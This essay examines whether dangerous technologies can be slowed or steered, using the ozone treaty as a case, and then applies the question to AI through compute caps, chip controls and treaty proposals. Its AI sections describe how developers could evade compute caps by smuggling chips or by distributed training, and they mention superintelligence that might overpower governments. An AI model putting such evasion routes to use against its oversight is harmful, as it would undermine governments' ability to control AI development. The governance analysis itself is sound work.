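In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that people probably can't prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least while the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. But they can affect how fast technologies develop and sometimes which comes first. He called for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous, and named this strategy "differential technological development". In biology, for example, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors to come before new germ weapons.

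Bostrom considered a development that helps attack and defence equally to be neutral, but an advantage if a responsible country makes it. That exception is hard to apply because nearly every government considers itself responsible.

In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink, Sandberg and three colleagues, including Allan Dafoe, turned the idea into a principle for governments, charities and companies that fund research. The principle covers safety, defensive and substitute technologies. In a later revision they described it as one way to generate options and said it was no substitute for wider regulation. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024), also renamed it.

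A safety technology changes the dangerous technology itself. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with coded locks to prevent unauthorised use. The armed forces resented the locks and took years to install them properly, and Sandberg notes that officers may have set some of the codes to all zeros. He concludes that safety features often fail when designers add them late.

A defensive technology reduces the harm a dangerous technology does without changing it. Sandberg's example is the seat belt, which is odd because a seat belt is part of the car. A better example is encryption that can withstand quantum computers, which cryptographers developed before anyone had a quantum computer powerful enough to break the older kind. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 do not affect the newer standards, so this defence has already proved useful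 against a different threat.

A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal. Some researchers want to protect wild animals with vaccines that a live virus carries from one animal to the next. A vaccine that worked without the virus would be a substitute, because nobody would have to release something that spreads by itself.

It may be easier to speed up a helpful technology than to stop a harmful one. A single laboratory can defeat a ban, but a single funder can also get a useful project started. If ten funders each have a 20 per cent chance of backing a project, the chance that at least one does is

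1 − 0.8^10,

or about 89 per cent. Scientists also tend to welcome new money and resist bans.

Early spending can have large effects too. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped has doubled. After ten doublings a panel costs about 11 per cent of the original price, so people who bought expensive panels early helped make the later ones cheap. Sandberg thinks the wartime atomic bomb project and the Apollo moon programme each sped up their technologies by a decade or more. But he considers them poor models because each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget and was part of an arms race.

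### The ozone layer

The best-documented case of steering concerns chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. Companies began using these chemicals in refrigerators in the late 1920s because the alternatives were poisonous or flammable. CFCs were neither, and they were cheap, so manufacturers also used them in spray cans, foam, air conditioners and cleaning fluids.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs might destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. CFCs are stable enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks off their chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules because the reaction leaves it unchanged.

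A few countries, including the United States, banned CFC spray cans in the late 1970s. Pump sprays could do the same job, but refrigerators and foam needed new chemicals. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2021) reports that some manufacturers started looking for them but gave up around 1981. They expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and they saw little sign that governments would force anyone to switch.

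In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50 per cent cut in CFCs by 1998 and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Agreement was uncertain until the last minute. President Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, unexpectedly overruled members of his administration who opposed it.

Many people have since claimed that the treaty succeeded because substitutes were already available. To test this, Dugoua counted American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 possible substitutes. She compared them with patents and articles about other industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection with ozone. After 1987, patents on the substitutes rose by 400 per cent relative to the comparison group, and articles rose by 500 per cent. A second statistical method gave increases of about 135 and 180 per cent.

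Patents on substitutes rose gradually after governments signed the treaty, which suggests that most of the work was new. If companies had been hiding finished substitutes until the treaty made them profitable, Dugoua argues, they would have rushed to patent them as soon as it was signed.

Chemists had known about the replacement molecules for decades. CFC-12 contains two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, which does less damage to ozone, and replacing both gives HFC-32, which contains no chlorine. Companies still had to learn how to make such chemicals cheaply, whether they were toxic, and how to adapt millions of machines to use them.

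As research made the switch cheaper, governments could tighten the treaty, and amendments in 1990 and 1992 replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete ban. Production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80 per cent within a decade of the treaty. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's weather agency (WMO), reports that levels of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have dropped by about a third since around 2000, relative to levels before the ozone hole. If current policies continue, the agency expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic and by 2040 over most of the world.

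The treaty has not stopped every emission. In 2018 scientists discovered that somebody was secretly making CFCs again, and others traced much of the pollution to eastern China. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research on how space debris and leaks of ozone-depleting chemicals used as raw materials in factories could together delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. But the ozone layer can tolerate some cheating. *Existential Risks* uses ozone-destroying chemicals as an example of a danger for which imperfect regulation may be enough, unlike a self-copying machine, where one breach could be fatal.

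The HFCs that replaced CFCs do not harm ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. CFCs are too, so the switch still helped the climate. Governments did not agree to cut HFCs until 2016, in the Kigali Amendment to the treaty. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

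### When another route helps

The ban on CFCs worked because engineers could find another route. Customers wanted cold food and cheap foam, and most did not care which chemical provided them. When governments banned CFCs, engineers developed safer substitutes. Proponents of the inevitability argument treat this same ability to find another route as evidence that bans are futile.

Steering a technology works when the harm comes from the method and not from the capability itself. Refrigerators can work without destroying ozone. But an atomic bomb is destructive whether it uses plutonium or enriched uranium. After Israel bombed Iraq's reactor, Iraq turned to enriching uranium, a route that was no safer.

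Competition also helped the treaty. A company that switched to an expensive substitute on its own would have lost customers to rivals that still sold CFCs. Once the rules covered all the main producers, and trade restrictions made staying out costly for countries, companies competed to find the cheapest substitute. Dafoe's mechanism, in which competition forces people to adopt a technology, can therefore push them towards a safer one if governments change what is profitable.

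### Lions and lambs

von Neumann thought this kind of sorting was hopeless. In his view, useful techniques are such near neighbours of harmful ones that nobody can ever "separate the lions from the lambs." Attempts to keep military science secret, he said, succeed for perhaps half a decade, and a division between useful and harmful subjects would probably disappear within a decade.

CFC-12 and HFC-32 differ by only two atoms, but governments could ban one and allow the other because a laboratory can easily tell them apart and a factory can make the second without making the first. Von Neumann's objection applies much more strongly to knowledge. A scientist who learns which mutations let a flu virus spread between mammals may help others prepare a vaccine, but she has also learned how to make the virus more dangerous.

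He also assumed that a separation would have to be permanent, though he admitted that a few years' gain could be important for military secrets. A few years can be just as important for a defence. If a vaccine takes four years to develop, keeping a dangerous method secret for five is long enough. Some secrets also last longer than he expected. Sandberg reports that American secrecy orders on patents appear to have kept inventions out of public use, and that they reduced further work on those inventions even after the government lifted them.

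Von Neumann advised relying on "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", since no path for progress would be automatically safe. The ozone treaties fit that description well. He was right that governments couldn't settle the matter once and for all, but they didn't need to. They made a modest cut, tightened it twice, and later returned to deal with the substitutes.

### The Collingridge dilemma

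In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British historian of science, argued that people can easily change a technology when it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, companies and customers depend on it and resist any change.

CFCs should have been close to the worst case for steering a technology. Nobody suspected they were harmful for more than forty years, and by then they were in kitchens and factories all over the world. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the legal scholar Edward Parson counts newly discovered ways of causing harm among the hardest risks to manage, and gives CFCs as an example.

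Governments avoided the dilemma by acting before they were sure. Scientists did not firmly establish that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole until March 1988, six months after the treaty. *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021) notes that the worldwide phase-out also began long before the science was certain. Because the first cut was modest and governments could revise it, a mistake would have been fairly easy to correct.

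Parson argues that forty years of experience contradict the most pessimistic version of the dilemma. New machines often do harm in familiar ways. A new combustion engine will emit pollutants that chemists already understand, so regulators don't have to wait for the damage before acting. In other cases people know less about the risk but have more control. Nobody can list every way an airliner or a nuclear reactor might fail, but few organisations run them, and engineers can build in several layers of protection.

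The dilemma is more serious for technologies whose effects depend on what millions of people choose to do with them. Parson mentions gene-editing kits, which hobbyists could buy for about $200. Once such kits are common, he thinks governments can do little except hope for the best. He would rather they intervene earlier, on weaker evidence, with rules they can loosen or tighten. He admits that this would shift power from elected bodies to technical experts and raise hard questions about accountability.

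Correcting mistakes later also requires that the damage be reversible, as Parson notes about regulators' pattern of catching up late. The ozone layer is expected to recover even though people thinned it for decades, but an escaped organism that kept multiplying might leave no time for a second treaty.

### Which technologies reduce risk?

People have often been wrong about whether an invention would make the world safer. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he replied that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how surfaces could avoid reflecting radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers translated it and used it in designing a stealth bomber.

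CFCs replaced more dangerous refrigerants but damaged the ozone layer, and the chemicals that replaced CFCs contributed to climate change. Each replacement solved the known problem and created another. Containment methods in biology could go wrong in a similar way. Some scientists want to give engineered organisms a different genetic code so that they can't exchange genes with natural ones. A mirror bacterium would be an extreme version of this idea, and its isolation from other life is part of what would make it dangerous.

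Even supporters of the strategy can disagree about the same technology. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) among the technologies especially worth promoting, because it could help with other dangers. Sandberg also describes this argument, but his main concern is that powerful AI might arrive before anyone knows how to make it safe.

Some prediction is still possible. Anyone could have foreseen that nuclear weapons would be more destructive than ordinary ones, because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. When a technology improves in small steps, its early versions show what later ones may do. Sandberg concludes that the strategy works best when a helpful technology acts directly on the problem and people can agree on how to measure the result. A general-purpose technology such as the internet meets neither condition, but replacing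 CFCs met both, since chemists could test whether a substitute contained chlorine and satellites could measure the ozone.

He also observes that people who disagree about whether a technology is good often agree on what would make it safer. For example, supporters and opponents of research on dangerous viruses can both want better vaccines.

### When is a delay worth having?

A delay has lasting value if something useful happens in the meantime. Take the disease and the vaccine again. If a rule delays the disease by d years, it may also slow down the vaccine, perhaps by c years for every year it delays the disease. The dangerous period then lasts

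(B − A) − (1 − c)d

years. With an original gap of ten years and a delay of five, the results depend heavily on c.

| Effect on the vaccine | c | Dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 0 | 5 years | 10% |
| Slows as much as the disease | 1 | 10 years | 18% |
| Slows more than the disease | 1.5 | 12.5 years | 22% |

When c is 1, the rule only postpones the danger. This can happen if the same researchers work on both the dangerous technology and the defence, or if nobody pays for a defence until the threat is real. People still get five more years without the danger, and a bomb that arrives after a war has ended may do less harm than one that arrives during it. Drug laws show how c could exceed 1, because they have cut scientific research far more than drug use. A ban on dangerous biology could have the same effect if responsible laboratories obeyed it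 and others ignored it.

Time can also help people find out whether a technology is dangerous at all. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) analyses this in an economic model in which harms can also become harder to repair as a technology spreads. If they do, introducing the technology gradually is better than waiting for the same length of time and then releasing it everywhere at once.

Slowing down can increase the total risk if it prolongs a dangerous period without making it much safer. A 2 per cent yearly risk for ten years adds up to about 18 per cent, while a 1 per cent risk for 25 years adds up to about 22 per cent. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds this effect in a model of AI development. A rule that limited the risk at each moment raised the overall chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points when safety research was a quarter as productive as the model normally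 assumes.

The speed of the threat also matters. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models a race between technology that helps a state build nuclear weapons in secret and technology that helps others detect the attempt. With moderate improvements in detection, the modelled chance of a secret programme succeeding within ten years is 17 per cent if the weapon-building technology doubles in power every three years, and 26 per cent if it doubles in just over two. Larger improvements in detection, starting in the first year, reduce those chances to about zero and 13 per cent.

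These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, and they do not show how much timing alone contributes, because the better detection programme is both larger and earlier. But when the threat doubles every seven months, the risk is 39 per cent even with the larger programme, and further spending on detection achieves little. The paper suggests that governments would then have to slow the threat through export controls, or give states less reason to want the weapons.

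## Does the argument hold for advanced AI?

People now make the inevitability argument most often about advanced AI. The argument is stronger for AI than for most technologies because the commercial rewards are huge, the United States and China are rivals, and anyone can copy software. But training the best systems still takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can afford. How well the argument holds depends mostly on how long that remains true, and on whether those companies and their governments can trust one another enough to hold back.

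### No law forbids it

In a 2014 article in The Independent, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell applied the first premise to AI. They wrote that no physical law prevents particles "from being organised in ways that perform even more advanced computations" than human brains do.

It is very hard to deny that physics allows machines to perform more advanced computations than human brains. Brains already show that matter can think, and nothing suggests that evolution found the best possible arrangement. Landauer's bound, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is no obstacle even at a brain's 20 watts, and a data centre can use far more power. Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek went too far when they wrote that "there are no fundamental limits to what can be achieved". The speed of light and the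 second law of thermodynamics constrain any machine, but those limits are too distant to protect anyone from dangerous AI.

They complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was studying the risks, but they did not claim that somebody was bound to build such a machine. In the short term, they wrote, AI's impact depends on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can, and physics does not settle either question.

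### Vinge's "someone else"

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted machines of greater than human intelligence and said he would be surprised if they arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He expected progress after their arrival to be so fast that nobody could foresee the results, and he called this point the Singularity.

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. He argued that each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first."

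But if every government forbade the work, that "someone else" would have to be a private group working in secret. Such a group would now struggle to get the equipment. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, may take 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. (Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, and is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.)

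Vinge also thought that nobody could confine a superhuman machine, and he listed human extinction among the possible results. If he was right, whoever built one first would gain no lasting advantage from it. Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, relies on this point in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). He argues that no country has an interest in anyone building a technology that could overpower every government, including its own. But systems just short of that threshold are extremely useful, and nobody knows exactly where the threshold is. A government could have good competitive reasons for each step and still end up building a system it never wanted.

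Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence: a single computer, a large network, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. He took this variety as a reason for confidence that it would be achieved. But he also said that the first three depended on better computer hardware, so limits on hardware could hold back all three.

Vinge argued that people couldn't prevent the Singularity, but he thought they were free to choose how it started. He compared it to an avalanche that people set off themselves, and said they might not know which push was the right one.

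### Who wants superintelligence?

Many people oppose developing superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a halt. The signatories included Steve Bannon, a strategist allied with Donald Trump, and Mike Mullen, formerly America's most senior military officer. In a poll released with the letter, 64 per cent of American adults agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent supported the present unregulated development (Fortune, 2025).

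A poll that accompanies a campaign deserves some suspicion, and the nuclear surveys showed how much a question's wording can matter. Still, wording alone is unlikely to explain a 59-point gap. Moral and prudential objections to superintelligence are evidently common, so the second premise is no more of an obstacle to restraint here than it was with nuclear weapons. However, a handful of companies make the decisions, and the objectors can influence them only through governments, customers or the companies' own staff.

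### Two ways round a limit on computing power

Most plans for holding AI back rely on limiting computation. Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it performs well, and the number of arithmetic operations this takes is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. A government that controls the chips can, in principle, cap that number. In Chapter 8 of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium, since both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Software, by contrast, spreads easily and costs almost nothing to copy.

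One way round a cap is to find better algorithms, which reach the same capability with less computation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If a capability takes C operations today, then after t years it takes

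C / 3^t.

A capability that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need 10²⁴ / 243, or about 4 × 10²¹, after five years. A cap still set at 10²⁴ would then permit models far more capable than the ones it was meant to stop.

Estimates of the rate vary a great deal. Barnett gives a range from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Operations needed after one year | After five years | Time to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² |
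|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²¹ | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 10²³ | 10¹⁹ | 2 years |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 years |

The highest rate surely can't last for five years, because 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations is about a second's work for one advanced chip. But even the lowest rate makes a big difference to who can build what. A group with 16 advanced chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about two years to complete 10²⁴ operations, but only about three days to complete 4 × 10²¹.

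Progress also comes in jumps. According to Scher and colleagues, the transformer design behind today's language models cut the computation needed about sevenfold, roughly two years' worth of progress at once. Even if a regulator lowered the cap by a third or a half each year, a single new idea could leave it too high.

The other way around a cap is to find other hardware. A developer might smuggle chips, hide them in a military site, or buy them from a country that ignores the rules. It might also use distributed training, splitting the work among many clusters that are each too small to attract attention. Barnett notes that leading AI companies and smaller groups keep publishing ways to do this efficiently. More speculatively, someone might invent a way to make AI chips without today's gigantic factories. Barnett thinks this is unlikely to happen soon because new manufacturing processes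 have usually taken decades to mature.

A cap on training also does not cover improvements made afterwards. Developers can get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each problem.

### Are chips a lasting chokepoint?

For now, very few companies supply the most advanced AI chips. Miotti points out that TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, and NVIDIA in the United States produces most of the leading designs. AI data centres use as much power as small cities and show up in satellite images. Chips, unlike uranium, could also have controls built in. Aguirre says manufacturers could make a chip reveal its location, connect only to approved chips, or stop working unless its licence was renewed.

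The United States already uses this chokepoint against China by restricting chip exports, but Chinese companies have still trained good models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Barnett reports that chips are still spreading through smuggling and legal sales. But most of the world's AI chips remain in American data centres, as one would expect if the controls had limited how many China could get, though American companies may also have spent more. At best, the controls seem to have delayed Chinese companies, and these figures don't show how much smaller the gap would be without them.

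A delay of that kind helps less with AI than it did with nuclear weapons, because a finished model is easy to copy. A country with the design for an atomic bomb could not use it without the material, but someone who steals a model's weights has nearly everything they need. The weights of the largest freely available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive, and a model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. A shortage of chips can therefore slow whoever trains a dangerous system first, but it hardly slows those who steal or download the system afterwards.

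The chokepoint also weakens as algorithms improve, but that improvement comes from people's research, which governments could restrict. If restrictions cut the yearly fall in the computing needed from threefold to 1.2-fold, the drop from 10²⁴ to 10²² would take about 25 years instead of four. Scher and colleagues think this might be possible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research. But if AI systems learn to do the research, tracking human researchers will be of little use.

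### A ban by treaty

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues tries to close off two routes to dangerous AI, large training runs and further research. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones uncontrolled. Nobody could keep more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The coalition would restrict research into more capable general AI and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and spying. It would use export controls and sanctions against countries that refused to join and, as a last resort, disrupt their projects.

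These limits are severe. Companies could keep using their existing models but could not train another as large as DeepSeek-R1, which exceeded the limit fourfold. The restrictions would last until researchers had built up a years-long record of making AI systems do what people intend, which might take decades.

The threefold estimate shows why the draft can't rely on controlling chips alone. After five years of ordinary progress at that rate, what once took 10²⁴ operations would take 4 × 10²¹, below the draft's threshold for monitoring. Without the ban on research, the rest of the agreement would gradually stop working.

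Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, and would create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They argue that the present course is worse for such abuse, because it might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They also admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

Miotti wants a similar ban and is encouraged that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But ten countries have built nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which later gave them up. If the danger comes from building superintelligence at all, a treaty would have to prevent construction much more effectively than the Non-Proliferation Treaty has.

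Evidence about chips is relevant only to whether governments could enforce a ban. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to want a ban, even one that would be easy to enforce.

### How governments could lose the choice

*The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, considers a more modest aim than a ban, which is to keep governments able to restrain AI if they all come to want to. Barnett finds 15 ways they could lose that ability, in four groups: governments lose track of the hardware, limits on training stop working, somebody builds a catastrophically dangerous model, or politics gets in the way.

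He also judges how easily people could undo each one. He considers five almost impossible to reverse: continued progress in algorithms, a new and more efficient kind of AI, and the development, release and autonomous spread of a dangerous model. He rates four as reversible, and three of those are political: the influence of AI companies, states' refusal to accept inspection, and the lack of credible enforcement.

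On Barnett's account, governments could change their minds about inspections next year, but nobody can make researchers forget a better algorithm or prove that every copy of a model is gone. People who call AI inevitable tend to assume nearly the opposite, treating governments' unwillingness to cooperate as fixed.

He concedes that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and he concludes that governments should act early. That reasoning needs some care, since an unknown threshold could justify almost any measure at almost any time. His proposals are fairly modest, though, and none of them would stop anyone from training a model today. He wants governments to track chips, sell access to them over the internet instead of shipping them to small buyers, keep the supply chain concentrated, and make companies report what their models can do.

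### Companies that want to slow down

The heads of the leading AI companies now say they want to go more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on what developers and governments do, and so isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants to slow down. So he thinks people can delay and steer the technology but can't prevent it.

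He proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, speed limits to stop AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. He also wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls.

It is hard to see how a pause can be infeasible if slowing or steering AI is feasible. Barnett argues that both take largely the same monitoring, because each side must be able to check what the other is training. Amodei could answer that a slowdown requires less of everyone, so governments are more likely to accept it and have less to gain by cheating. Most of his stated reasons against a pause, such as AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely, explain why he doesn't want one but have little to do with whether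 it is possible.

Amodei's proposals have been received coldly outside Anthropic, Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had responded to Amodei's first essay on the subject in September. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse and that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, since regulation changes what is profitable. But Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time, and he saw no reason to let the leading company set the pace for everyone.

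OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI models, with perplexity as the shared measure, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, called on AI developers to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become and to have safeguards in place before each increase, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

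A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026), gives OpenAI's perplexity figures. They fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 0.91 for GPT-4 in 2023, 0.76 for the current GPT-6.2 Astra, and 0.73 for a model that OpenAI has not released. Perplexity as usually defined can't go below 1, so these are presumably logarithms. More than half of the fall came in 2026. An agreement would be much simpler if it limited one number that every company can calculate. But a model can become more useful by working longer on each problem while its perplexity stays the same, so companies could respect the limit and still build more dangerous systems.

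Both companies have also voluntarily delayed work on their models. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its strongest models in September 2026 to catch up on safety work, and said this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. On 30 November Anthropic postponed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Vinge's argument gives no reason to expect either decision, since both companies had powerful motives to continue. But these are delays of weeks, and OpenAI complained that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether its rivals kept to the same standards.

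### Washington and Beijing

Governments have done less than the companies are asking for. American legislation has largely stalled. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, attributes this to Republicans following President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation. This may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, though the White House could still resist.

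The US government can act quickly when it wants to. Miotti recounts that in 2026 it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos, and that the company had to disable both. Anthropic has since released newer Fable models, so this was only an interruption. The controls worked because the models ran on the company's own servers, whereas no government could have switched off a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

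Relations with China have improved a little. In June the historian Niall Ferguson described two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers, limited only by money and physics. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) found little sign of an arms control agreement. In November Amodei welcomed a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents, set up around a Chinese state visit in September. The hotline is useful in a crisis, but it doesn't restrict either country's AI development.

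A report described in Axios' *First look* (2026) recommends a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries would move towards superintelligence gradually and reveal everything except their models' weights. One of its writers, Daniel Kokotajlo, said it was worth recommending the right policy even to an audience that would probably not listen.

Nuclear history partly supports that attitude. Hatz cites research on the years from 1944 to 1951, when the shock of the atomic bomb led governments to seriously consider some proposals that would normally have looked naive. Such periods are short, so it helps to have a plan ready. But China may see Amodei's combination of cooperation and export controls as a way to lock in an American lead, much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

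### "The genie is already out of the bottle"

Some American legislators decided early that they could do little. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the statements by theme and found that industry witnesses kept repeating three ideas, which senators took up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must lead.

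William Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because anyone can send software around the world at the press of a button. Senator Cory Booker also said there was no way to put the genie back. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of the pause that some experts wanted, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared AI to a gold rush with no rules.

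Dally was right about software, but his own company designs most of the chips it needs. Blumenthal's reasoning was circular. He expected no pause because there were no rules, while chairing a subcommittee whose job was to consider them. Leach notices that the industry also contradicted itself by describing AI as unstoppable while warning that heavy regulation would stifle it.

The study can't show that this talk changed any votes. Booker used the image of the genie at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker did not get it from Dally. Blumenthal may also have been making a sensible forecast about Congress, and so far he has been right. Leach doubts that AI will ever do what the companies promise, but that doubt is much harder to hold now than it was in 2023. The study still supports the more limited finding that senators who thought superhuman AI might be a few years away did not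 seriously discuss slowing it down, and that the reason they gave was that nobody could.

### Can the belief make itself true?

Believing that a technology is inevitable can make it so if people will hold back only when they expect others to. Suppose ten companies could each build a dangerous system, and each will refrain if it expects at least seven of the other nine to refrain. They will all race if they all expect a race, and all refrain if they all expect restraint. Either prediction would come true with the same technology and the same motives.

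Now suppose that some of the ten companies will race whatever the others do. If there are two such companies, each of the other eight still sees seven others refraining, so all eight continue to refrain. If there are three, each of the remaining seven sees only six others refraining, so all seven join the race.

Vinge assumed that all ten would race regardless. If so, calling the race inevitable makes no difference, and only enforcement can help. The founders of Mechanize clearly want to automate work whatever others do, but several of the most important developers describe themselves as more reluctant. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. OpenAI's complaint about its rivals' standards is what a company would say if it were willing to accept limits that everyone kept. However, companies have an obvious reason to describe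 themselves as reluctant, so their statements are weak evidence until somebody offers them an agreement they can check.

In this model, a government only has to stop the few companies that would race anyway, and let the others see that it has. That would be fairly easy while a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips and there are ten companies to watch. If better algorithms cut that to 16 chips, there could be thousands of groups to watch, and some would probably race whatever they believed about the rest.
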